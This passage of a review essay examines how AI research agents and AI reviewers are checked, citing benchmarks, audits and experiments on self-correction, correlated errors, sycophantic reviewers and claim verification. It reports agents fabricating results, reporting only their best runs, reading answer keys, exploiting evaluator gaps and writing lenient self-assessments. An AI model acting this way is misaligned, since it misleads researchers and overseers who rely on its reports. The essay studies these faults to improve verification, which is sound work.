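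Another remedy is to hide who wrote the draft. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from someone else. A designer can easily make use of this by giving the critic the draft in a new conversation, without the author's reasoning. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics system that separates its agents' contexts to reduce self-confirmation. A new conversation keeps the author's reasoning from influencing the critic, but it doesn't correct the model's false beliefs. Developers could measure the benefit by showing one critic the same drafts with and without authorship information.

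An internal reviewer can also find the right faults without the work improving. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished conference paper. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' own reviews had raised many of the same objections. On one paper, ten rounds of self-review never recommended acceptance, though most returned a "weak reject" while the experts rejected the paper outright. The agents largely failed to fix the problems and gave too much weight to the most lenient of their review tools. Two papers are a small sample, but in both, failing to act on criticism mattered at least as much as any faults the reviews missed.

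Where a system sends its reviewer's criticism may explain some of these errors. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) describes a vaccine-design project in which the reviewer repeatedly sent its corrections to the agent that wrote the text. That agent can soften a claim, but only the agent that ran the experiment can fix the evidence behind it. Objections to the evidence should therefore go to the agent that ran the experiment and block the paper until someone has dealt with them.

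### Mistakes that different models have in common

Using a critic from another company helps avoid shared errors only if the two companies' models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

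| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3 | 12.7 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0 | 33.3 |

Choosing models from different companies made their errors only slightly more independent. On Helm, two models from one company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. On Hugging Face the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added another 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. This makes it harder for a designer to find critics that are both capable and different from the model they review.

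These percentages leave out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so they are not the c in the formula above. Some of the shared "wrong" answers may also be right and the answer key wrong. But answer-key mistakes probably don't explain most of the agreement, because every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more than random choice would predict.

Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company to grade the other models, using its own answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A cheaper, weaker model used as a critic may therefore reject the best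 work of the model it reviews.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample answered wrongly. No panel drawn from those models could have caught these errors by voting. If each model had independently missed half the questions, the expected number that all of them missed would be practically zero. On one question, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 of them did.

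*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same problem in law rather than science. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, and the paper presents this as a sign that the group collectively "knows" it, but 15 random guessers would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. The comparison between the vote and the best model is sounder, although a user needs questions with known answers from the same field to know which model is best.

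Debate is the main alternative to voting, in which each agent answers alone. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers, argue and revise. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same number of model calls, because sampling a model several times and taking the most common answer often improves accuracy by itself. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) calls repeated sampling a critical baseline, since outside feedback may be unnecessary if sampling achieves the same gain. Huang and colleagues found that debate did worse on school mathematics problems than a majority vote over an equal number of answers. They used an older model and a task with short, definite answers, so their result doesn't settle which method is better for scientific hypotheses.

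Debate is still likely to disappoint because agents' errors are no longer independent once they have read each other's answers, and a confident mistake can spread to agents that had been right. Debate has a clearer advantage when one agent brings evidence that the others can inspect, such as a paper that contradicts the hypothesis. A sensible procedure is to collect the critics' judgements separately, then let the critics discuss only the points where they disagree.

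### Reviewers that approve too much

A shared tendency to say yes is especially damaging because each additional reviewer then adds only another approval. Mesut Cicek's team at Washington State University gave ChatGPT 700 hypotheses from research papers and asked ten times whether each was true. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI with Science?*, the team used GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini. The first dates from 2022 and the second is a small, cheap model from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest critics can do now.

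ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time, which the team described as about 60% better than chance. Guessing on true-or-false questions gives 50%, and 80% is 60% of the way from there to a perfect score. But ChatGPT recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses as false. If both figures describe the same answers, at most 24% of the hypotheses can have been false, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%, so the test shows little ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The answers were consistent only 73% of the time, but combining ten of them would not remove a bias they all share.

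*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewers against papers designed to deceive them. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments, inventing the data and drawing figures from them. It used one of five strategies or all of them together. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper. Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to the conference ICLR 2025 to set the pass mark, so that the panel would accept about the same share of papers as the conference, 31.7%.

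| Strategy | Accepted (%) | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary improvements | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| Choose favourable comparisons | 32.0 | 35.2 |
| Add invented but precise statistics | 53.5 | 31.8 |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0 | 30.6 |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4 | 34.1 |
| All five | 52.0 | 51.7 |

With a slightly lower pass mark, the reviewers accepted 82.0% of the papers claiming extraordinary improvements. Nearly all the integrity concerns came from o3, so a majority rule across the three models would have discarded most of the warnings. Reviewers also gave acceptance-level scores to papers they had flagged. o3 did so for 52% of the papers with invented statistics that it flagged.

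Jiang and colleagues proved that, if reviews are independent, averaging more of them brings the panel's score closer to its expected value. The proof is sound, but it concerns random variation. If all three models tend to overrate a polished fabrication, averaging their scores brings the result closer to a value that is too high.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in 50 real submissions and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, yet acceptance also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved them, but the best detector, o3, classified only 67% of the papers correctly and flagged 45% of the real ones. GPT-4.1 flagged none when it also had to write a review. Jiang and colleagues recommend that an integrity concern block acceptance until a senior reviewer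 overrides it, which would at least stop a reviewer from noting a fabrication and then passing the paper.

The test was hard on the reviewers because the author was deliberately dishonest, all four models came from one company, and the reviewers could neither search the literature nor see any code. It was easier in one respect, because the author never saw the reviews. An internal system usually revises a draft until its critics are satisfied, and a model could learn to produce whatever they approve of without anyone intending to deceive.

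### How models respond to pressure

A critic may recognise a fault and still give way to the agent or person in charge. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntegrityBench, a test of this behaviour. It pairs one scenario for each of 18 kinds of misconduct with a nearly identical scenario in which the same request is legitimate. In one pair, a colleague asks the model to delete three contaminated samples, which would make the result statistically significant. The laboratory notebook records the contamination only in the legitimate version.

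Each scenario comes with ten multiple-choice questions. One asks the model to name the misconduct, if any, from 19 options. Three ask what it would do in hypothetical situations, and six ask for decisions based on the supplied data. The integrity score averages these three parts, so the naming question counts as much as all six data questions combined. Tripathi and colleagues ran every scenario without pressure and under four kinds of pressure, such as a personal appeal from the principal investigator. The 18 model variants, which included versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 68.7 out of 100, while guessing would score about 18.

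Three of the behaviours matter particularly for internal review:

| Behaviour | Meaning | Mean score | Range over models | Mean score, legitimate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic revision | Changing a conclusion to agree with an authority | 67.9 | 53.3–88.9 | 82.7 |
| Hypothesis anchoring | Interpreting evidence to favour the initial hypothesis | 58.0 | 34.5–67.8 | 75.5 |
| Novelty inflation | Overstating originality or playing down earlier work | 66.5 | 47.8–78.9 | 63.2 |

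Low scores may largely reflect models naming the misconduct wrongly, since across the whole benchmark they averaged 80.8 on the data questions and only 56.8 on naming the misconduct. A score of 58.0 therefore does not mean that models anchor on a hypothesis 42% of the time. Each row also depends on one scenario and its legitimate twin, which is too little to rank the behaviours. The test used models alone, without the search tools or critics of a full research assistant.

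IntegrityBench offers stronger evidence about shared errors. All 18 variants, from five model families, scored between 36.7 and 38.9 on experiment overfitting (fitting an experiment too closely to one dataset or expected result). Such similar scores suggest that the variants failed the same questions. A panel with one critic from each family would probably have failed them too.

Direct appeals from a named authority lowered the average score on the misconduct scenarios from 74.8 to 68.8. Designers should leave the user's hoped-for result out of a critic agent's prompt because it creates similar pressure. Telling critics to be stricter could easily make them reject a properly documented analysis because it looks like misconduct. Models scored 86.3 on the scenario about p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, but 42.0 on the matching scenario with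 a legitimate analysis.

### Reviewing with the code

*A Society of AI Scientists* reports the broadest test of agents checking one another. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues posted the preprint on the research platform alphaXiv in November 2026, and Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data, mostly about small language models. People chose the broad topics and paid for the computing, while the agents chose the hypotheses and did the research. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

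Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in total. This looks more encouraging than the research on self-correction, probably because these agents could run another analysis and find that it contradicted them. The laboratory also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so agents lost less by correcting a claim. But the number of corrections doesn't measure how many false claims went uncorrected.

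One laboratory founded a journal in which AI agents served as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent editor wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

When the referees stopped work because the laboratory's credit had run out, the editor read the code of three submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt supplied the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell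 from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts that ran on the submitted data. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of 156 major criticisms and 24 of 120 minor ones. The text-only reviews were therefore useful as suggestions for what to test. Accepting every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and ignoring the minor ones would have missed serious problems in up to 24 papers.

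Running the code helps even when the critic and the author are the same model, because the output doesn't depend on the model's judgment. This check works best when the author has kept good records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents looked for deliberately corrupted claims in the reports of three research systems. The agents found a larger share of the corrupted claims in DiscoveryAgent's reports and records than in those of Kosmos or a simpler coding agent, even after adjusting for difficulty. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the test, so outside replication would be useful.

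A reviewer that sees only the final code may also miss earlier runs. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that a team including Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University caught two research systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of the AI Scientist, running an experiment several times and reporting only the best result. A critic that reran the chosen experiment might well get the same number, and would need a log of every run to discover the selection.

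A failed rerun is harder to interpret than a successful one. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes agents that tried to reproduce claims from leading papers at ICML 2026. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, only eight had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. Some of the other 84 papers may be wrong, but the agents could also have misread claims or set up the software badly.

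Code cannot correct a faulty interpretation. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Every number in such a paper can be right. Some agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests too quickly, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Catching these errors requires a critic that understands the experiment, and that critic can still miss them if it has the same blind spots as the system it reviews.

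### Few new ideas from the agents

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints written by humans. Two Gemini models rated the texts on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 2.08 higher for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results.

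The high mark for matching claims to evidence is hard to believe, since the agents' own journal had flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The Gemini judges also read only text, and in the same experiment, all 21 text-only judging setups tested failed a basic check using scrambled words. There is no more reason to trust the small difference in novelty than the large difference in rigour.

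Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies on continual learning, or how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, with 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier adds that 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, versus 11% of the agents' studies. The conferences had selected the human papers partly for originality, and the agents' work had gone through no similar selection, so the gap looks larger than it would against ordinary human preprints. Still, selection seems unlikely to explain all of it.

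Feedback between agents may have narrowed their ideas further. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on whichever idea was ahead early and explored less. A system that uses critics to guide its generators could hide the scores until several lines of work have produced results, and pass on only the specific faults each one needs to fix.

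## Checking each claim against its source, code or data

In claim verification, the system breaks a draft into separate claims, finds the passage, log entry or code behind each one, and tests whether that evidence supports the claim as worded. It then corrects, weakens or removes the claims that fail. By contrast, referees who read only the finished text may suspect a problem but can't see what the program did.

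Suppose an assistant has trained a program to find tumours in medical scans and drafts this sentence: "Our classifier, which averages three neural networks, reached 87.3% accuracy on new patients, beating the best published method by 5 points because it ignores background noise." Each of the five claims in this sentence needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Where to look | Evidence found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
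| It averages three networks | Code | Three networks, averaged | Keep |
| It was 87.3% accurate | Log of the final test | 873 of 1,000 scans correct | Keep |
| The test used new patients | Code that divides the data | New scans, but some from patients in the training data | Correct to "new scans" |
| It beat the best published method by 5 points | The cited paper | 82.3%, on a different set of scans | Remove, or run that method on the same scans |
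| It did so because it ignores background noise | Ablation results | No such experiment | Weaken to a hypothesis |

The accuracy figure is correct, so a checker that only compared numbers with logs would have approved the claim. The serious error is "new patients", because a program tested on people whose data it was trained on may do much worse on other people. To find that error, a checker has to read the code that split the data into training and test sets.

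Software can compare a number with a log entry exactly, but deciding whether a paper supports a sentence, or whether code matches a description, takes judgement. Most systems give these checks to an LLM, which may share the author's mistakes. A system that deletes every unverifiable sentence can also make a method look better than it is, because it will delete the report of a failed experiment if the log is missing.

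### A score from the wrong run

*ScientistOne* traces a score reported by version 2 of the AI Scientist to its source. The system had worked on Prism, a task about distributing language models over a set of processors, where a higher score is better. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39, which was 11% higher than the 22.79 scored by the program submitted with the paper. The Google team behind the audit found 25.39 in a summary of the system's ablation experiments, where it belonged to a different version of the program.

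The mix-up happened because the AI Scientist's writing model receives results from all four stages of the search and can pick a number from any of them. The same thing happened in three more of its papers. The Google team calls this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% too low, so the writing model may sometimes have picked the wrong number by mistake.

The 25.39 was in the system's own records, so a verifier that searched them for a matching number would have passed the claim. The link between a claim and its evidence therefore has to identify the run that produced the submitted program, and the verifier has to check the claim against that run.

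### How ScientistOne builds a paper

Google published ScientistOne in May 2026. In July, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presented the same system under that new name. The system's Chain-of-Evidence rule requires every claim to have a recorded trail back to a source that supports it.

The rule covers four types of claim. A cited paper must exist and match the description of it. A number must match a recorded output, and a description of a method must match the code. A conclusion must follow from claims that themselves have support. This last requirement is easy to miss, even in a paper that sets it out. *ScientistOne* states that all the systems it tested matched or exceeded human experts on all five tasks, but its results table shows three of the systems doing worse than the experts on Cloudcast, a task about moving data between cloud services cheaply. The claim does hold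 for the ScientistOne system itself.

The first module, the Problem Investigator, reviews the literature. It starts from two to four papers and follows their references and citations through Semantic Scholar, up to two steps away, which yields 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. An LLM rates their relevance and keeps about 500. Other agents read roughly 100 of these in full and write a brief with the best known results, a plan for the experiments and 25 to 40 references. If fewer than five papers are relevant, the module stops, since a weak starting point would affect everything after it.

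The Discovery Engine then tries several approaches in parallel. An agent writes a program for each, the task's official evaluator scores it, and the system replaces the weaker approaches with variations on the best. At the end it discards programs flagged for breaking the task's rules, selects the highest scorer among the rest and runs ablations on it. According to Meng and Pfister, the evaluator's outputs go into a read-only record, so the writing model can't adjust the evidence to fit the text.

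The Paper Writer first drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to, for example, a line in the log or an entry in the bibliography. Software checks that each of these items exists and that the main score belongs to the selected program. The second check would have caught the 25.39 figure. A critic agent then looks for problems that software can't detect, such as an unfair comparison, and another step rewrites or drops the faulty claims. The cycle repeats until it stops producing improvements, and a model then writes the paper.

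Turning the outline into prose can introduce new errors, so a Claim Verifier checks the full draft again. It compares numbers with evaluator logs, citations with the abstracts of the cited papers, and methods with the experimental logs. An LLM then rewrites the sentences that fail. Meng and Pfister describe rewording overstated claims rather than removing them, while *ScientistOne* describes removing claims that cannot be supported.

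Some of these checks are fairly loose. An abstract may leave out the restriction that makes a citation wrong, such as a trial's exclusion of children. The number check accepts a difference of 5%, so a claim of 87.3% would pass against a log entry of 85.0%. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as reading the "80" in "80GB" as a result. That is a good record for copying numbers, but a number can match its tag even when the tag points to the wrong experiment. The system strips the tags from the finished paper, so readers need the underlying records to follow them.

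### The audit of 75 papers

The same team built an audit that works on any system's paper, code and bibliography. It has four checks:

- Score verification reruns the submitted program and compares the result with the paper.
- The specification check asks whether the program broke the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a gap in the scoring. Several LLM judgements decide by majority.
- Reference verification looks up every bibliography entry in four academic databases.
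- Method–code alignment has an LLM read the method section beside the code, again with a majority vote.

Some evaluators give slightly different scores each time, so the team ran each one five times. A reported score passed if its relative difference from the average s̄ was no more than

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reruns. If they averaged 200 with a standard deviation of 1, the limit would be 1.5%, and any reported score from 197 to 203 would pass.

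Five systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems. The score check leaves out one problem because its scores depend on hardware speed.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | Phantom references | Methods matching code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
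| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The reference column mostly reflects how each system found its references. DeepScientist, with 21% phantom references, and AI-Researcher, with 9%, filled their bibliographies from the model's memory. The AI Scientist took its references from a database and had no phantom references, even without a claim verifier. AutoResearchClaw's three phantom references were the same entry repeated in three papers. The entry came from a hand-made list that gave a real paper the wrong title. The figure of 337 also needs explaining, because *ScientistOne* gives an average of 55 bibliography entries for each of the system's papers, which would come to about 830.

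The audit tests whether a reference exists but not whether it supports the text, which its designers list as a limitation. Experience with Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, suggests that this limitation matters. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, Aletheia invented far fewer titles and authors with web search, but it still sometimes misrepresented the real papers it cited.

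A score check can fail for several reasons. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the rerun lacked helper files, and others ran under a slightly different evaluator. DeepScientist's only failure was treating a cost as a score, which made the worst result look like the best. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the system had computed a different quantity and presented it as the score. The paper was internally consistent, so a reviewer who read only the text would have had little reason to object.

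Method descriptions differed most from the code in AutoResearchClaw, whose writing stage is not given the logic of the program it describes. One of its papers reported a score within about 3% of the rerun but described three techniques that the code did not contain, so reproducing the score would not have exposed the false description. Meng and Pfister's announcement uses the phrase "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" to illustrate this fault in competing systems, but *ScientistOne* shows that the phrase comes from the ScientistOne system's own misaligned paper, the one whose program never called an LLM. Checking the announcement against its source would have caught this error.

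ScientistOne's result of zero rule violations is also doubtful. One task involves rearranging a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. Programs from three systems raised their scores by mixing up the columns in a way the evaluator did not detect. The audit counted this against AI-Researcher but not against DeepScientist, where two of five judgements flagged it, or ScientistOne, where only one did. *ScientistOne* discloses this in a footnote. If the audit had counted all three cases, AutoResearchClaw would be the only system with no violations on this check.

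The comparison favours ScientistOne more generally, because Google's researchers designed the system and the audit around the same rule and adapted the competing systems to tasks they weren't built for. The AI Scientist, for example, is designed to train neural networks, and the researchers advise leaving it out of comparisons on task rules and method–code alignment. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for failures the checks missed. An outside group should repeat the audit, ideally including human-written papers. Without them it is hard to know how bad 5 of 12 is, since the agents that reran leading ICML papers also failed to reproduce many of those papers' claims, according to Qazinform.

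Papers that pass verification can also still be weak science. An automated reviewer running on Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, compared with two for the next best system. Three papers on the same load-balancing problem scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. The rejected papers tended to contain phrases such as "near-optimal", which the Claim Verifier doesn't fully cover because there is no single number to compare them with.

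### Penalties and log checks in Co-Scientist

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026) describes an extension of Co-Scientist that runs experiments and writes papers as well as generating hypotheses. Thirty experts gave 450 reviews of papers that the software had written from start to finish. They did not know which system had produced each paper. The abstract reports that Co-Scientist's "reliability modules" reduced hallucination and plagiarism, but it gives no rates.

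The rates come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, which summarised an article in The Decoder, so they are third-hand and need checking against the full paper. According to TechFeed, the experts assessed 150 papers.

| Problem | Co-Scientist with modules (%) | Co-Scientist without modules (%) | Comparison system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main results | 4 | 46 | 90 |
| Entirely fabricated data | 0 | Not given | 44 |
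| Content close to plagiarism | 16 | Not given | 60 |

The drop from 46% to 4% is the most useful figure here because it compares the same system with and without the controls. If the 150 papers were divided equally, 4% would be two papers out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%, all far below 46%.

TechFeed describes two controls. One checks the numerical claims in a paper against the logs of the code that ran and removes any that don't match. The other adds a penalty for fabrication and plagiarism to the reward that guides the system. Without a penalty, rewarding a system for impressive papers encourages it to invent results when an experiment gives poor ones.

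A penalty works only as well as the detection behind it. Suppose an honest paper with a disappointing result earns 5 points and a fabricated success earns 8. If the system catches fabrication with probability q and deducts P points, honesty pays better when

8 − qP < 5, or P > 3/q.

A penalty of more than 6 points is enough if the chance of detection is 50%. If the chance is 5%, the penalty must exceed 60 points, and no penalty is large enough for a fault that the checks never detect. The published comparison switches both controls on or off together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

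According to TechFeed, Schmidgall said that some method descriptions still differ from the code and some papers still report results selectively. A check that compares numbers with logs would likely miss both problems, because a false description may contain no numbers and a selectively reported result still matches its log entry.

A claim can also be too broad even when its numbers are correct. Co-Scientist designed a medical question-answering system that beat six leading models on a health benchmark. When three doctors compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which was which, TechFeed reports that it was significantly better in only one of nine categories, the risk of harmful answers. The logs can confirm that the system scored higher on the benchmark, but the claim that it gives doctors better answers has to be checked against the doctors' ratings, which mostly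 don't support it.

### Faults that only the full record reveals

Nihar Shah's group found that Agent Laboratory and version 2 of the AI Scientist reported only their best runs. Both systems also fabricated results when experiments went badly, according to NDTV, which cites a report in *Science*. Shah said finding the misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing".

The best of many runs can look convincing by chance. If a method has no real effect and each run has a 5% chance of a falsely significant result, the probability of at least one such result in 20 independent runs is

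1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an agent reports only its successful run, that run would still pass any check against its own log and code. Shah's team therefore wants AI research tools to log what they tried, what failed and what they reported. Software outside the agent's control should write this log, since an agent that can leave a run out of the paper could also leave it out of its own notes.

Schmidgall, who also co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the group's core findings were worth taking seriously. He added that current systems carry warnings that human oversight is needed. Researchers under pressure to publish may still not check every step, and Shah's examples were subtle enough to get past them.

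An agent can also run a smaller experiment than it planned and not report the change. The smaller experiment would be acceptable if the paper disclosed it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an independent evaluation of the first AI Scientist. The plan called for cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts and tests on each in turn, and this was to be repeated for several values of k. After later changes, the code in effect tested only one value, but the paper still described the full set. The agents in *Beyond Execution* that cut their training passes to save computing power did much the same.

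To catch an undisclosed reduction, a checker has to compare the paper with both the plan and the runs. Rasheed and colleagues suggest storing requirements in a form that software can test, for example k = 2, 3, 4 and 5, instead of in a prompt that the model may lose track of. The system could then block any description of the full experiment until the log contained a run for each value.

More recent models still have these problems, though the best have improved. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a test by university researchers and US national laboratories in which scientists set the questions and standards in advance. Of 135 papers written by nine agents, 114 had integrity defects. Some described experiments that never happened, and others had figures that differed from the logs or contradicted the code. GPT-6 Astra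 passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four. The other six agents never passed.

This 84% failure rate counts any integrity defect, so it isn't comparable with Co-Scientist's 4%, which counts only fabricated main results. Reviewers judged 58 of the agents' 64 self-assessments too lenient, which is a good reason to have other software, or a person, compare the paper with the logs.

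### Measuring whether claims can be checked

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, which defines claim drift, also reports confirmed mismatches separately from unverifiable claims. It presents Xcientist, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that records the source passages behind an idea, each change to the design, and the experiments required to support a conclusion. Its audit checks for claim drift between the literature and the idea, between the idea and the code, and between the experiment and the conclusion.

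An agent may set out to add a component to an existing model but build a replacement for the model instead. Xcientist's first attempt at traffic forecasting did this, and the replacement performed worse than the original. Such a change of plan becomes drift between idea and code if the paper still attributes the result to the added component.

With D confirmed mismatches and U unverifiable claims among N claims checked, the rate of claim drift is

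(D + U) / N.

Xcientist's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across three research tasks and was lower than three competing systems' rates in all nine comparisons. The developers then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on every claim that had been unverifiable. The table pools the developers' counts and combines the mismatches from both searches.

| System | Claims checked | Mismatches at first (%) | Unverifiable at first (%) | Mismatches after second search (%) | Still unverifiable (%) |
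|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 0.9 | 50.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 5.4 | 58.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 5.7 | 41.8 | 18.9 | 5.7 |

At first, Xcientist and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches, so their claim drift differed almost entirely because of record-keeping. The second search found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable claims and mismatches in 35. Most of these claims were sound, but the missing records had also hidden many errors, particularly in the competing systems. A high rate of unverifiable claims therefore suggests that some of them are wrong.

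These figures depend on an LLM's judgement. When people reviewed 20 of the claims, they kept 14 of the automated labels. In five of the other six cases, they found records that supported claims labelled unverifiable. As with ScientistOne, the developers audited their own system. The systems also made different claims, some of which were probably easier to support than others.

Good records also make it easier to word a conclusion correctly. Xcientist designed a memory system for LLM agents that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64% less text per question. Some of the tests that would isolate each component were missing, so the evidence supports a claim about the whole system but can't show which component was responsible.

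Rasheed and colleagues propose four broader measures, which apply to literature reports as well as experiments. They call a system auditable only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them. Each measure has a weakness that a developer could exploit, even unintentionally.

| Measure | Calculation | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims | Attach a path to everything, relevant or not |
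| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations | Make only safe claims |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts reported ÷ all conflicts among the retrieved sources | Retrieve mostly papers that agree |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim | Make only simple claims |

Provenance soundness is close to citation precision. A model scores how strongly each source supports the claim, and the citation counts if the score is above a chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold lowers the result even if the report stays the same. Contradiction transparency is the more original idea. A report on ego depletion that cited only the early positive studies could have full coverage and soundness, but it would lose marks for contradiction transparency if the system had retrieved the failed replication and left it out. There would be no penalty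 if the system had never retrieved the replication.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented report on whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate. Its three claims score 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency when the system does not show its reasoning, and 1 on all three measures when it records each step. Because the report is invented, these scores are not evidence that recording steps improves real reports.

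They also argue that ordinary logs are not enough because they record what an agent did but not why it drew a conclusion. In one case they cite, the first AI Scientist was supposed to make training more efficient. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet the paper claimed better efficiency because accuracy had risen. Evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to work out what had happened. A graph linking the claim to the goal and the measurements would have made the contradiction much easier to find.

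If an LLM writes the "why" for each step in such a graph, that explanation is another generated claim and may not be the real reason for the output. Links to measurements and source passages are safer because someone else can check them. Rasheed and colleagues would also not call a system "auditable" if its claims can be checked only by repeating its experiments. That makes sense when the experiment is a month of laboratory work, but when it is a program that finishes in minutes, rerunning it is often the easiest check and the one a false claim is least likely to pass.

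Audit effort may matter most in practice. At six minutes a claim, a paper with 200 claims would take 20 hours to check. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating the effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim, but this method would rate a false claim with one irrelevant citation as very easy to check. Timing experts as they check a random sample of claims would be slower but more reliable, and the experts would also find how many claims in the sample were wrong.

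## Expressing uncertainty, declining to answer and human checkpoints

Claim verification checks sentences an assistant has already written. It would have less to check if the assistant declined to make claims it was likely to get wrong. LLMs seldom decline unprompted, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes to how developers train and test them.

### Why guessing pays

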